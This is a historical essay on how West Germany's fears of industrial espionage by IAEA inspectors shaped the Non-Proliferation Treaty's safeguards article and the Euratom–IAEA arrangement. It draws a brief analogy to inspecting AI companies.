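# The 1973 Euratom–IAEA safeguards agreement: West Germany's demands against industrial espionage and their lessons for AI inspections

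## What were nuclear safeguards before 1967, and who carried them out?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, measurements and inspections that an outside body uses to check that a country is not taking uranium or plutonium from its civil plants to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does this work worldwide. In the European Union, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) also does it, with its own inspectors. An agreement of 5 April 1973 joined the two systems. It grew out of a dispute that began in 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union were drafting a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The West German government objected that the treaty's inspectors could steal industrial secrets, and it delayed ratification until it had won limits on what they could see. Inspecting the companies that build AI systems raises a similar difficulty,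 because their models and methods are trade secrets too.

### One material, two uses

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, whose atoms split readily enough to keep a chain reaction going. Most power reactors need a richer mixture, so an enrichment plant first raises the uranium-235 share to around 3 per cent. A fabrication plant presses the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, stacks them in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies. Inside the reactor, the uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, while some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant can later dissolve the spent fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium and leftover uranium, both of which can go into new fuel.

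A bomb needs the same substances in purer form. Uranium enriched to about 90 per cent uranium-235 is weapon material, and most of the separation work needed to reach that level is already done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. Plutonium needs no enrichment, only separation from the spent fuel. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of it. Reactors are fairly easy to watch, because the material sits in large assemblies that a person can count. Enrichment, fabrication and reprocessing plants are harder to watch, because they handle uranium and plutonium as gas, powder or liquid, and small losses in the pipes and filters are normal.

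### What an inspector does

Most safeguards work is auditing. The plant's operator keeps books on every batch of nuclear material that arrives, leaves or changes form, and the inspector compares those books with the state's reports. The inspector then checks the books against the material itself by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples for a laboratory. The radiation from fresh fuel reveals how much fissile material it holds, so the inspector can measure it without cutting the fuel open. Spent fuel in a storage pond gives off a faint blue light, which helps to confirm that the assemblies are what the operator declares them to be. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a store, and cameras film who comes and goes.

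Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), who have worked on safeguards inside and outside the IAEA, trace much of this toolkit to the 1960s in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*. They describe a system that grew piecemeal, in which one safeguards agreement would introduce a new measure, such as seals and surveillance, and later agreements would adopt it.

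Besides checking the books and weighing material, an inspector has to know something about how a plant runs to judge whether its figures are plausible. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), which set out the IAEA's rules in force at the end of the 1960s, therefore required a state to hand over design information in advance and allowed inspectors to check a plant's measuring instruments, its operating characteristics and the operations under way there. Much of this information would also have been useful to a competitor.

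### The IAEA's powers and their reach

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. That agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957 with two tasks, promoting nuclear energy and making sure that its help served no military purpose. On paper its inspectors had very wide powers. Article XII of the IAEA's statute gave them "access at all times to all places and data", and to any person whose work involved the material or equipment under safeguards. The state could send an official with them, as long as the official did not delay them. Another article forbade the agency's staff to disclose any industrial secret they learned on duty.

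These powers applied only where a state had accepted them. Under the statute, joining the agency did not oblige a state to accept inspection, as *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* (1973), a German legal survey of nuclear controls in Europe, stresses. Inspectors came if a state had obtained nuclear material or equipment through the IAEA, if a supplier and its customer had jointly asked the agency to check a sale, or if a state had volunteered a plant. Everything else in the country could legally remain outside safeguards.

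The IAEA introduced its working rules in stages. The first set, in 1961, covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, in practice mostly research reactors. A broader system, INFCIRC/66, followed in 1965, and the IAEA extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fabrication plants in 1968. Safeguards followed the material, so if a state burned safeguarded uranium in a reactor, the resulting plutonium was also under safeguards.

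How often inspectors could visit a reactor depended on its nuclear material, measured in effective kilograms, a unit that weights material by its usefulness for a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of reactor fuel at 3 per cent comes to 1,000 × 0.03², or 0.9 effective kilograms, and a tonne of weapon-grade uranium at 90 per cent comes to 810. Each reactor was rated by the largest of three amounts: the material in the plant, the yearly throughput, or the plutonium it could make in a year. A reactor rated at one effective kilogram or less got no routine inspections. Above that, the permitted number rose in steps to twelve a year, and above 60 effective kilograms inspectors had a right of access at all times. This included large power reactors, which make well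 over 60 kilograms of plutonium a year.

Plants that handled loose material faced a stricter rule. Inspectors could enter a fabrication plant at any time if more than five effective kilograms passed through it in a year. At 3 per cent enrichment, five effective kilograms is about five and a half tonnes of uranium, a small output for a commercial plant. The same threshold applied to reprocessing plants, and the IAEA expected to keep inspectors in the largest ones continuously.

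The IAEA had little to inspect at first. According to Carlson and colleagues, its safeguards work began in 1962 in Japan, Finland and the Congo, and at four reactors that the United States had volunteered. By early 1969 it had 40 safeguards agreements with 30 states, but its inspectors had not yet checked a West German plant.

### Euratom's own inspectors

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty founding Euratom in March 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. Their declared aim was to build a nuclear industry together. Drawing on American and British archives, Ozga (2001) recounts in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* that some of them also wanted to keep West Germany's nuclear programme inside a common framework.

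Euratom's inspectors had much the same right of entry as the IAEA's. Article 81, which survives in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), gives them access at all times to all places, data and persons concerned with the material. But Euratom had more power over states and companies. A member state could not choose which of its civil plants to submit. Euratom dealt directly with the companies running the plants, which had to declare the plants' technical characteristics, keep accounts and report their stocks every month, so that Euratom could match one plant's shipments against another's receipts. If an inspector was refused entry, Euratom could seek an order from the European Court of Justice. It could also punish a company, in the last resort by taking away its nuclear material or placing it under outside management for up to four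 months.

Euratom's inspectors, however, checked only that material went to the use its owner had declared. France was working on a bomb and had insisted that the treaty not rule out military use. The treaty exempted material undergoing special processing for defence. Euratom argued that the exemption began only at that late stage, but France applied it to its whole military chain, and in 1961 it refused inspection of its plutonium works at Marcoule and its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. Euratom's system was a stronger check on private companies than the IAEA's, but it had a large gap as a check on governments. The Soviet Union, which could not observe Euratom's inspections, was suspicious of the whole arrangement.

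### The bargain of 1958

The United States was the West's main supplier of enriched uranium, and it normally sold on condition that American inspectors could check how the buyer used it. West Germany had accepted such terms in a 1956 agreement and again in the 1957 agreement that replaced it. In early 1958 Euratom asked the United States to drop the condition and rely on Euratom's inspectors alone.

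Washington agreed after about three months of talks. Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), which the two sides signed on 8 November, sets out the terms. They planned power reactors of proven American types with a total output of about one million kilowatts, at an estimated cost of $350 million. The United States would lend up to $135 million of this and sell Euratom enriched uranium containing up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235. Most of the uranium was for power stations and could be enriched to no more than 20 per cent, but the Americans could supply small amounts enriched to as much as 90 per cent for research reactors.

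In return Euratom guaranteed that nobody would use the American material, or any plutonium made from it, for weapons or any other military purpose. That went further than Euratom's own treaty. Euratom also promised not to pass the material on without American consent, to run its inspections on principles set out in an annex, and to consult the IAEA so that the two systems would be "reasonably compatible". The Americans gave up the right to inspect the plants themselves, but their officials would visit often to check that the system worked, and the whole programme depended on their continuing to find it satisfactory.

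The Eisenhower administration wanted a united Western Europe with West Germany tied firmly into it, and it feared separate French and German nuclear programmes more than a European one. It also wanted a market for American reactors. Ozga reports that the American negotiators were convinced Euratom would break off the talks rather than admit inspectors from either the United States or the IAEA. The Europeans objected to being given a lower status than Britain or Canada, and they did not want officials from the Soviet bloc in their plants. They also wanted to keep commercial secrets from American inspectors, an argument that Bonn would take up nine years later, in 1967.

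The State Department also accepted the deal because it had a low opinion of America's own safeguards. *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written in June 1960 to prepare for questions from Congress, records officials' view that these safeguards had "very little validity in fact" because the country was unable or unwilling to police them properly. On that view, Washington had traded a right it hardly used for a working inspectorate. American officials also counted on rivalry inside Euratom. Charles van Doren, who later worked on non-proliferation in the US government, recalled that they did not expect Euratom to be lax with West Germany as long as France wanted to prevent a German bomb.

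Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, fought the arrangement. He complained that the United States now sorted countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all. American officials worried that Japan would ask for the same treatment, as it eventually did.

The bargain worked out less well than Washington had hoped. By mid-1960 the reactor programme had drawn only one firm proposal, from Italy, because the energy shortage that had inspired it was over. Euratom largely confined visiting Americans to its headquarters, where they could discuss methods, but Ozga found that they could not read the inspection reports or compare a plant's stocks with its books. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge whether Euratom's safeguards were effective, although the agreement gave the Americans a right to that assurance.

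### The treaty and West Germany

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in March 1970, made inspection a duty, where before it had been by invitation. A state without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them, or seek help in making them. It also had to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether bought or produced at home. The states that already had nuclear weapons took on no such duty. The article on safeguards was so contentious that the United States and the Soviet Union left it blank when they presented their joint draft in August 1967.

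West Germany's signature on the treaty mattered most. In 1954, as part of the settlement that let it rearm, it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. That promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere or shared with others, and there were reasons to doubt it was final. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told his cabinet in 1956 that he hoped to gain the means of producing nuclear weapons through Euratom. In 1957 and 1958 West Germany, France and Italy planned a joint weapons project, which Charles de Gaulle ended after he returned to power in France. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to open their own plants to the IAEA if West Germany did the same, but Bonn did not accept. Japan, the other large industrial power without the bomb, delayed its own ratification until Bonn ratified. When West Germany finally signed in November 1969, the British foreign secretary,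 Michael Stewart, said that the treaty's whole future had depended on a country that had renounced making nuclear weapons years before.

West German companies already had Euratom inspectors in their plants. Ratifying the treaty as it stood would have added IAEA inspections of roughly the same intensity and cost, while the companies' French competitors would have faced only Euratom's.

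## What did West Germany fear that inspectors would learn?

West German politicians feared that inspectors looking for missing plutonium would also learn how a plant worked, and that competitors would soon know it too. They worried most about inspectors from the Soviet Union and its allies, which belonged to the IAEA and could supply some of its staff. The complaint became a national issue in February 1967, two months after the West German government learned that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of their draft treaty. Many of those who raised it also had political or military reasons to dislike the treaty, and American officials suspected that those reasons mattered more.

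### What there was to learn

At the end of 1966, the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre started up a test facility for fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they burn. Early in 1967 work began there on a plant to reprocess 30 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and planners expected to decide in 1972 whether to build one for 800 tonnes. West German engineers were also developing the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium with far less electricity than the method the Americans used. Manufacturers hoped to sell complete reactors abroad.

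In a reprocessing plant, inspectors have to know how much plutonium normally stays behind in the waste and the pipes, and a chemist can judge from that how good the process is. They can infer something about a fuel factory's costs from the amount of scrap. They can work out from a reactor's records how much heat the operator gets from a tonne of uranium, which would interest a company bidding against the manufacturer for an export order. In a centrifuge plant, they might learn something just by seeing the machines.

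The plants with the most secrets to protect also faced the closest inspection. A tonne of spent fuel from a power reactor usually holds at least five kilograms of plutonium. At that rate, the small Karlsruhe reprocessing plant would have handled 150 kilograms of plutonium a year, thirty times the threshold above which the IAEA could have access at any time.

On 23 January 1967 the analysts Botzian and Nerlich wrote a confidential paper on the treaty at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a research institute that advised the government. They argued that Bonn should not accept IAEA inspection while East and West still disagreed about what the treaty meant. They thought inspection would mainly affect the development of reactors that could compete for export, and other work meant to close the "technological gap" with the nuclear powers. They also objected that patent protection was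 weak.

An inspector was the obvious person to carry trade secrets to a competitor, since he might go back to a job in his own country's nuclear industry when his contract ended. The IAEA's secrecy rule bound him, but a company would have had trouble proving that a process in a Soviet plant came from a visit to Karlsruhe. A patent would not have helped much either, because it is valid only in the country that grants it.

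Suspicion extended beyond the Soviet Union to the other nuclear-weapon states. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of British reports from 1967, governments across the European Community worried that the IAEA would absorb Euratom's powers and that inspectors from the nuclear-weapon states would then carry out commercial espionage. American and British companies wanted to sell reactors to the same customers, and their own plants would have stayed exempt from inspection. An article in the IAEA's bulletin says that the non-nuclear states therefore insisted that the nuclear powers open their civil plants to inspection as well. Canada, which had no bomb and was not in Euratom, also complained that it would be at a commercial disadvantage if its competitors escaped inspection.

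### The outcry of February 1967

In July 1966 American negotiators still spoke of "IAEA or equivalent" safeguards, which could include Euratom's. The draft article that Washington sent to the Euratom governments at the end of January 1967 named only the IAEA. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later compiled a secret history of the talks, which the State Department released in 2018. According to this history, George McGhee, the American ambassador in Bonn, warned at once that the Germans would resist any weakening of Euratom and would bring up espionage by East European inspectors.

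Public attacks on the treaty started a few days later. On 5 February Werner Marx, a defence specialist in the Christian Democratic party (CDU), told the newspaper *Die Welt* that the Soviets could paralyse whole branches of industry on the pretext that West Germany was secretly arming. On 11 February Fritz Berg, president of the Federation of German Industry, said that under an unamended treaty scientists would have to emigrate and the country would be reduced to an agrarian state. Adenauer, 91 and out of office, said in Madrid on 16 February that Moscow wanted control over German atomic energy and, through it, over much of the economy. He called the treaty the Morgenthau Plan squared, after an American proposal of 1944 to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauss compared it to the Treaty of Versailles. The tabloid *Bild* complained that the new treaty would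 turn the owners of atomic weapons into inspectors of industry worldwide.

Berg was talking about exclusion from research, and Marx and Adenauer about Soviet interference, so none of these statements is quite an allegation of spying. That allegation appears in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes 1967), a secret memorandum of 1 March by the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau. The memorandum attributes it to two members of parliament, Erik Blumenfeld of the CDU and Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg of its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and to various scientists.

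The government made the claim in private too. Foreign Minister Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat who supported the treaty in principle, went to Washington on 8 February. An American chronology published by the National Security Archive, a research organisation that collects declassified documents, lists industrial espionage among the subjects of his talks. In March, he and Swidbert Schnippenkoetter, the government's disarmament commissioner, raised it again with William Foster, the chief American negotiator, who was visiting Bonn.

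In parliament in early February, Brandt put more weight on another commercial grievance, the technological gap between countries with and without nuclear weapons. He said that the treaty must not widen this gap, and that countries without the weapons should share in the civil know-how that came out of weapons work. The draft would also have stopped countries without nuclear weapons from developing nuclear explosives for digging canals, which people then took seriously as a business. On 17 February the cabinet resolved that inspections must not hinder German research or the commercial use of atomic energy.

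The scientists disagreed. Karl Wirtz, a reactor expert from Karlsruhe, told the cabinet's Defence Council that missing out on the by-products of weapons work would not harm German research, and Hughes heard that this had reassured most of the ministers present. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told CDU members of parliament on 21 February that the draft would damage both industry and research.

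Although the nuclear industry held the secrets, it had little to do with the campaign. Its association, the German Atomic Forum, published its first critical statement on the text on 27 February, and only because Gerhard Stoltenberg, the science minister, had urgently asked for one. The trade journal *atomwirtschaft* criticised the "hysteria" of the public debate and said that the country should welcome any step that made it harder for nuclear weapons to spread. The companies may still have had worries about inspection that they kept to themselves, because they depended on American uranium and had good reason not to quarrel with Washington.

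Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger said on the same day that the campaign had been too loud but had helped Bonn's negotiating position. Stoltenberg told parliament in April that the breadth and sharpness of the argument had been useful. Günter Diehl, a senior official under Kiesinger, recalled in 1990 that the chancellor had found some domestic resistance convenient, because he could tell the nuclear powers that without concessions the treaty would not get a broad majority.

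### How good was the case?

American officials answered the espionage charge mainly by pointing out that a country could turn down individual inspectors. Foster told Brandt so in February. In early March, Adrian Fisher's *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* passed on advice from Myron Kratzer, a US Atomic Energy Commission official just back from technical talks in West Germany. Kratzer thought Bonn would be satisfied if Washington confirmed in writing that the existing rules let West Germany refuse Soviet inspectors, and promised its support if anyone at the IAEA challenged a refusal.

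The promise of backing suggests that Kratzer thought a challenge was possible. Refusing an inspector would also have kept only that person out of a plant, while the plant's design information would still have gone to Vienna, where officials from both blocs worked. And if West Germany could reject every inspector from the East, Eastern countries could reject every inspector from the West. According to the answers American officials prepared for allied questions, in the National Security Archive's *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (1967), they would not trust Czechs to inspect Russians, so they could not expect Czechs or Russians to trust West Europeans to inspect one another. They were willing to support a right to reject inspectors from any nuclear-weapon state, which would have covered American and British inspectors as well as Soviet ones.

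Experience so far also supported the American position. The same prepared answers state that 25 countries, including the United States, had accepted IAEA safeguards on some of their plants and that none of their programmes had suffered. A confidential SWP paper from early 1967 described the IAEA's inspections to date as satisfactory for everyone involved, and another admitted that nobody could clearly judge whether, or at what point, stricter inspections would hinder peaceful work. Foster told Stoltenberg that two men had inspected the Yankee reactor, an American power station, in only two days. The IAEA had twelve inspectors in total that March.

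But this record came largely from reactors, the easiest plants to check. Inspectors could learn little from two days at Yankee about what they would need to see in a plant full of plutonium solution, and the treaty would require a much larger inspectorate. Most of the West German secrets would come later, in breeders and enrichment plants that nobody had built yet. The SWP analysts' uncertainty was reasonable and justified asking for careful rules, but it hardly justified the talk of West Germany becoming an agrarian state.

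Bonn wanted Euratom to carry out the inspections, although Euratom's inspectors had powers as broad as the IAEA's and some came from countries whose companies competed with West German ones. Unlike the IAEA, Euratom had no Soviet members and inspected civil plants in France, and companies could take disputes to the European Court. West Germany was therefore concerned more with who inspected, and whether competitors faced the same inspection, than with inspection itself.

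Soviet behaviour suggests that Moscow did not want the inspections in order to spy. In early 1967 Soviet negotiators were willing to leave the safeguards article out of the treaty, and American officials told the West Germans so. In March Foster reminded Kiesinger that the demand for inspections came from the United States and some of its allies. The Soviets did insist that if the treaty included a safeguards article, Euratom could not be left to check its own members.

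Foster conceded part of the argument when Brandt and Schnippenkoetter brought up espionage in March. He agreed that the IAEA's procedures could be abused, but added that they could be revised. He also accepted that safeguards should apply only to the nuclear material, since their purpose was to prevent the making of weapons. Fisher thought that writing this limit into the treaty could help a good deal with the German fear of "communist espionage".

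### What else Bonn wanted

Hughes did not believe that the commercial objections reached "the heart" of West German opposition. He traced the strongest feelings to an old fear that the United States and the Soviet Union would make a deal behind Bonn's back, and to the prospect of ranking permanently below Britain and France. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO and one of the treaty's fiercest opponents, told his American counterpart that it would "institutionalize inequality" among the main European countries. Hughes relied on newspaper reports, embassy conversations and informants, and Washington had an interest in treating complaints about its safeguards article as secondary. But the West German right made much the same argument among themselves. Alois Mertes, later a minister of state in the Foreign Office, wrote in 1969 that the treaty would freeze Germany into an inferior status. Krieger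 (1995) adds that Mertes, like most German conservatives of the time, also expected the treaty to block European integration, which he thought could advance only if it included security policy.

The idea of a European nuclear force lay behind this. Until 1966 the United States had supported a plan for a nuclear fleet that NATO countries would own and run together, and the draft treaty ended that plan. Strauss and Gerhard Schröder, the defence minister, reportedly warned the cabinet in January that the treaty must not rule out a future joint force. Perhaps 70 CDU and CSU members of parliament opposed the treaty partly for this reason, as did Schnippenkoetter, who ran the government's working group on the treaty and pressed the espionage argument on Foster. Brandt thought the question unimportant. He told journalists that a united Europe would not be bound by promises its members had made before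 it existed.

*The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin, 1967), a State Department paper for President Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral in April, attributed all of Bonn's problems with the treaty to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for ever when there was no prospect of the Soviet Union allowing Germany to reunite. In this view, the bomb was something to bargain with. The London *Times* had argued much the same in February, and called the worries about industry largely camouflage. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence estimated in 1966 that West Germany could produce enough material for a bomb within two years. Hughes shared the American embassy's suspicion that some critics wanted to keep the possibility of a bomb open, but noted that none of them had shown any sign of wanting to start a weapons programme.

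Part of the Defence Ministry wanted to protect secret research that it funded into the effects of nuclear explosions, for example on tank armour. In 1964 Bonn had asked Washington for a reactor that could imitate the radiation flash of a bomb. The treaty did not forbid such work, but some of the experiments resembled steps towards a weapon. The official who coordinated the research objected to IAEA inspection of his field as early as 1965, and he later helped prepare policy on the treaty. An SWP paper of November 1967 proposed exempting the whole field from inspection. No public evidence shows that the researchers designed weapons or that their work decided Bonn's policy, but the work gave at least one ministry a reason, which it could not state in public, to dislike international inspectors.

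People with no interest in nuclear weapons also worried about Euratom's future. On 7 February the West German ambassador in Washington, Heinrich Knappstein, told the State Department that France would never accept IAEA inspection and would probably stop cooperating with partners that did. He said Euratom would shrink into a loose research organisation, and in time the European Community would be at risk. Euratom officials thought it unrealistic to expect member states to keep paying for its inspectors once they also had the IAEA's. Schnippenkoetter called it discriminatory to put Euratom's members under both sets of inspectors. These arguments were partly commercial, because French companies would gain an advantage, but they did not depend on the risk of espionage by inspectors.

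Other countries with trade secrets reacted differently at first. Japan welcomed the safeguards article and asked for a stricter one. The Netherlands was also developing centrifuges, but its government wanted a single IAEA system for the whole world. A Dutch advisory commission dismissed Euratom's checks as "self-inspection". Both governments moved closer to West Germany's position over the year. Their early reactions suggest that having trade secrets did not by itself make a country resist the IAEA.

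The order in which Bonn raised its objections supports the same conclusion. Its first statement on the new draft, on 4 January, dealt only with security. The demand for industrial compensation first appeared in a secret Foreign Ministry paper of 20 January, when Bonn was finding that it could not change the articles on weapons. On 17 February Schnippenkoetter summed up the aims of his working group. It preferred to have no safeguards article at all. Failing that, it wanted an article that served only the treaty's purpose, applied equally to the nuclear powers' civil plants, protected Euratom, and relied on as few human inspectors as possible, with automatic instruments at key points instead. Protecting secrets was therefore one part of a fallback position. When Knappstein handed over a long list of amendments on 8 March, he asked for a time limit of five or ten years, easier withdrawal and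 a special status for countries with reactors, none of which would have prevented espionage.

The later record counts against the theory that West Germany's industrial complaints were camouflage for other aims. Kiesinger never approved the treaty, but Brandt signed it as chancellor, accepting unequal status and giving up any European nuclear force short of a full federation. If the complaints had only been a cover for those aims, his government could have ratified the treaty soon afterwards, but it held out for years over the terms of inspection. The commercial argument also mattered to politicians outside the hard-line opposition. In February 1967 the American embassy counted about 70 hard-line opponents who would vote against the treaty even if its text changed. Most of the CDU, and part of Brandt's own party, hoped instead for assurances that the country's position as an industrial power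 would not suffer.

West Germany wanted Euratom to do the inspections and the IAEA only to check the results. Fewer outsiders would then enter the plants, and Euratom would survive. Because the demand served both aims, the documents cannot show how much of West Germany's later persistence came from fear for trade secrets and how much from loyalty to Euratom. The demand might also have suited anyone who wanted to keep a military option open, although Euratom's inspectors would still have been in the plants.

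Washington could address the espionage argument more easily than West Germany's other arguments. It could change the rules for inspectors, whereas it had no way to offer West Germany equal rank with Britain and France, or a European nuclear force that Moscow would tolerate. After his talks in Bonn, Foster recommended setting aside the German proposals that Moscow would never accept and showing the West Germans how the treaty could meet their "realistic concerns".

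## How did Bonn get its demands into the treaty text?

Washington largely followed Foster's advice. It needed West Germany in the treaty, and it had promised its NATO allies not to agree to wording they had not seen. Moscow would not accept Euratom as the only inspector of its own members. Article III, which covers inspections, went through five main versions between January 1967 and January 1968 before the two superpowers agreed on one.

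### The American drafts

The draft treaty that Washington sent out at the end of January 1967 committed each state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards "on all its peaceful nuclear activities as soon as practicable". American and Soviet negotiators had settled on much the same article in November 1966, but without the phrase "as soon as practicable". State Department officials responsible for Europe wanted the phrase added to lessen the article's impact on Euratom. According to the history the State Department released, Washington was considering a transition in which the IAEA might check Euratom's safeguards, inspect in parallel with Euratom, or inspect plants jointly with it. The Euratom Commission in Brussels told its member governments on 10 February that the draft was unacceptable.

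Washington then looked for a formula that would keep Euratom's inspectors at work while leaving the IAEA responsible for the result. In early March, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had a memorandum ready for President Johnson proposing that the IAEA could verify Euratom's safeguards, meaning that it would check whether Euratom's own checks worked. Rusk hoped that West Germany or Belgium would put the text forward as its own. Fisher called this a mistake and preferred to keep the plain IAEA wording, with a few changes to reassure Bonn. A few days later Samuel De Palma, who was travelling with Foster, suggested to Schnippenkoetter, on a personal basis, that West Germany might explore the idea. The verification wording on which Bonn would insist for years therefore came in large part from the United States.

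The Germans made suggestions of their own during the same visit. Schnippenkoetter wanted inspectors to check only the flow of nuclear material, and Stoltenberg asked whether inspection could be automated. Both ideas later went into the treaty's preamble.

Under the next American draft, of 3 April, inspectors would check nuclear material, not the plants that held it. The draft recognised Euratom as an international inspection system and provided for an agreement under which the IAEA would verify that Euratom's safeguards were effective. If the two organisations had not reached agreement within three years of the treaty coming into force, the IAEA would apply its own safeguards. The US Atomic Energy Commission had insisted on this deadline, and the State Department had opposed it.

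Critics in Bonn called the deadline a "guillotine" and a "hand at the throat". It gave the IAEA, or any government that could influence it, a reason to let the talks fail, because IAEA inspectors would come in after three years anyway. The Netherlands indicated it could now join the treaty. When Euratom's ministers met on 10 April, Brandt praised the draft as a step in the right direction, which helped win over the Italians. However, the ministers did not accept the draft.

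The draft of 25 April came directly from talks between Bonn and Washington and had no deadline. Brandt presented it to parliament two days later, and the Soviet delegation in Geneva rejected it the same day. The rejection was predictable, since Hughes (1967) had reported on 12 April, in *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary*, that Moscow insisted on an article naming the IAEA and not Euratom.

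In May Rusk set out his plans in a confidential letter to Brandt. According to West German minutes, the United States would first argue for the April text and, if that failed, consult its allies again. As a last resort it might present the text in Geneva without Soviet agreement and blame the failure on Moscow's refusal to admit inspectors to Soviet plants.

### A "Soviet" draft written by both sides

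In the summer, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva began looking for a compromise without telling Bonn. On 26 August Foster explained to Alexei Roshchin, the chief Soviet negotiator, why the IAEA would have to reach an agreement with Euratom. Euratom legally owned all the fissionable material in peaceful use in its member states, and officials of the host countries could not inspect four of its plants without its consent. Shortly afterwards the American delegates George Bunn and Culver Gleysteen discussed wording with two Soviet colleagues. The Soviets would not name Euratom and expected Moscow to reject the word "multilateral", but they thought it would probably accept agreements that states made with the IAEA "individually or together with other states".

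Roshchin presented the resulting draft on 1 September. Under it, each state without nuclear weapons would accept IAEA safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that it was keeping its promises under the treaty. A state could make its agreement with the IAEA individually or together with other states. After the treaty came into force, the states would have six months to start negotiating and another eighteen to finish. The safeguards would cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, but the draft also extended inspection procedures to nuclear plants.

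Bonn received the text as a Soviet initiative. In 1987 Glenn Seaborg, who had chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, published a different account, based on what Bunn had told him, in which the negotiators agreed on the text among themselves, then sent it to Washington as a Soviet proposal and to Moscow as an American one. Rusk had promised Brandt not to change the American draft without consulting him, and a Soviet draft left that promise formally intact. The U.S. State Department's history treats the text as a Soviet compromise throughout. But it describes the informal drafting talks, and it records that on the day Foster received the text, he recommended it to Washington as the best the two sides could reach. That supports Bunn's account. The European Commission, into which Euratom's commission had merged in July, may have had some suspicion of this. Its memorandum of 13 September, available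 from the Wilson Center as *European Commission to the Council of Ministers on the Russian Draft* (1967), drew the governments' attention to the gradual convergence of the Russian and American positions.

Grewe told the NATO allies that the draft was the first sign that Moscow understood safeguards, but he thought it worse than the American one. It covered plants as well as material, and it did not mention verification of other inspection systems. He also doubted that "together with other States" covered Euratom, which in Bonn's view was a body above its member states, not just a group of them. The cabinet added that the treaty might freeze the IAEA's existing rules, which let inspectors enter the larger fuel plants at any time. By now Japan had similar objections. Its ambassador in Geneva told Fisher that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's rules and feared that the Soviets would demand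 inspection of every plant. The ambassador thought the treaty need only require checks on the flow of material.

Washington tried to settle these worries by explaining how it interpreted the September draft. In a note to the allies on 5 October, it said it could accept the text as it stood but would seek changes, including a sentence limiting plant inspections to what inspectors needed to check the material. It expected an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA to fall between a complete duplication of Euratom's work and a mere "paper inspection" of its records.

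This did not satisfy Bonn. On 12 October, Stoltenberg and the state secretary for defence, Karl Carstens, reportedly advised Kiesinger to sink the treaty, but Brandt persuaded him to take a more moderate line. The next day Brandt wrote to Rusk that West Germany had already given up its demand that the treaty impose inspection on every country. He called verification of Euratom's safeguards, as in the April draft, "the extreme position beyond which we cannot go". He would not accept "double controls", meaning IAEA inspections on top of Euratom's.

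### The five principles

On 24 October the Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, announced that the Netherlands would sign the treaty alone if the Euratom states did not agree soon. Foster and Roshchin had encouraged him. Had he carried out the threat, Bonn could no longer have presented its objections as those of Euratom as a whole. France had already said that it would not sign, so the decision lay with the other five members. Their foreign ministers agreed the same day on five principles, and experts finished the wording on 27 October:

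1. Safeguards under the treaty apply to nuclear material and not to plants.
2. In Euratom's member states, safeguards rest on an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.
3. Under that agreement the IAEA verifies Euratom's safeguards, and the two organisations negotiate how it does so.
4. Until the agreement exists, the treaty does not affect anyone's commitments to supply Euratom and its members.
5. Nothing in the article, such as a time limit, may weaken Euratom's position in the negotiations.

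The fourth principle concerned fuel. Every draft barred treaty members from supplying nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the material came under the treaty's safeguards. West German reactors could therefore lose their American uranium if the talks with the IAEA dragged on.

The principles committed the Euratom states to some form of IAEA checking on their territory, which Bonn and Brussels had resisted all year. They did not define verification. Earlier in October the European Commission had proposed methods like those of Euratom's 1958 agreement with the United States, under which visiting Americans had mostly stayed at headquarters. Bonn also circulated two full drafts of its own article, but the other four would not adopt them. On 31 October the NATO allies let the Americans negotiate on the basis of the principles, without committing themselves to the outcome.

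### A dispute over word order

Fisher gave Roshchin a new American draft on 2 November. It stayed close to the September text except on the points that mattered most to Bonn. It dropped the sentence extending procedures to plants. The paragraph requiring inspectors not to hamper economic development now also mentioned the safeguarding principle in the preamble, as the Germans had suggested. States now promised to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA, instead of "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards". They would negotiate this agreement, which had to follow the agency's statute and safeguards system. The new wording of the promise shows Bonn's own pressure most clearly because, as Foster noted, West Germany was the only Euratom member that had suggested dropping the IAEA's name from it, and the Dutch had been quite willing to keep the name.

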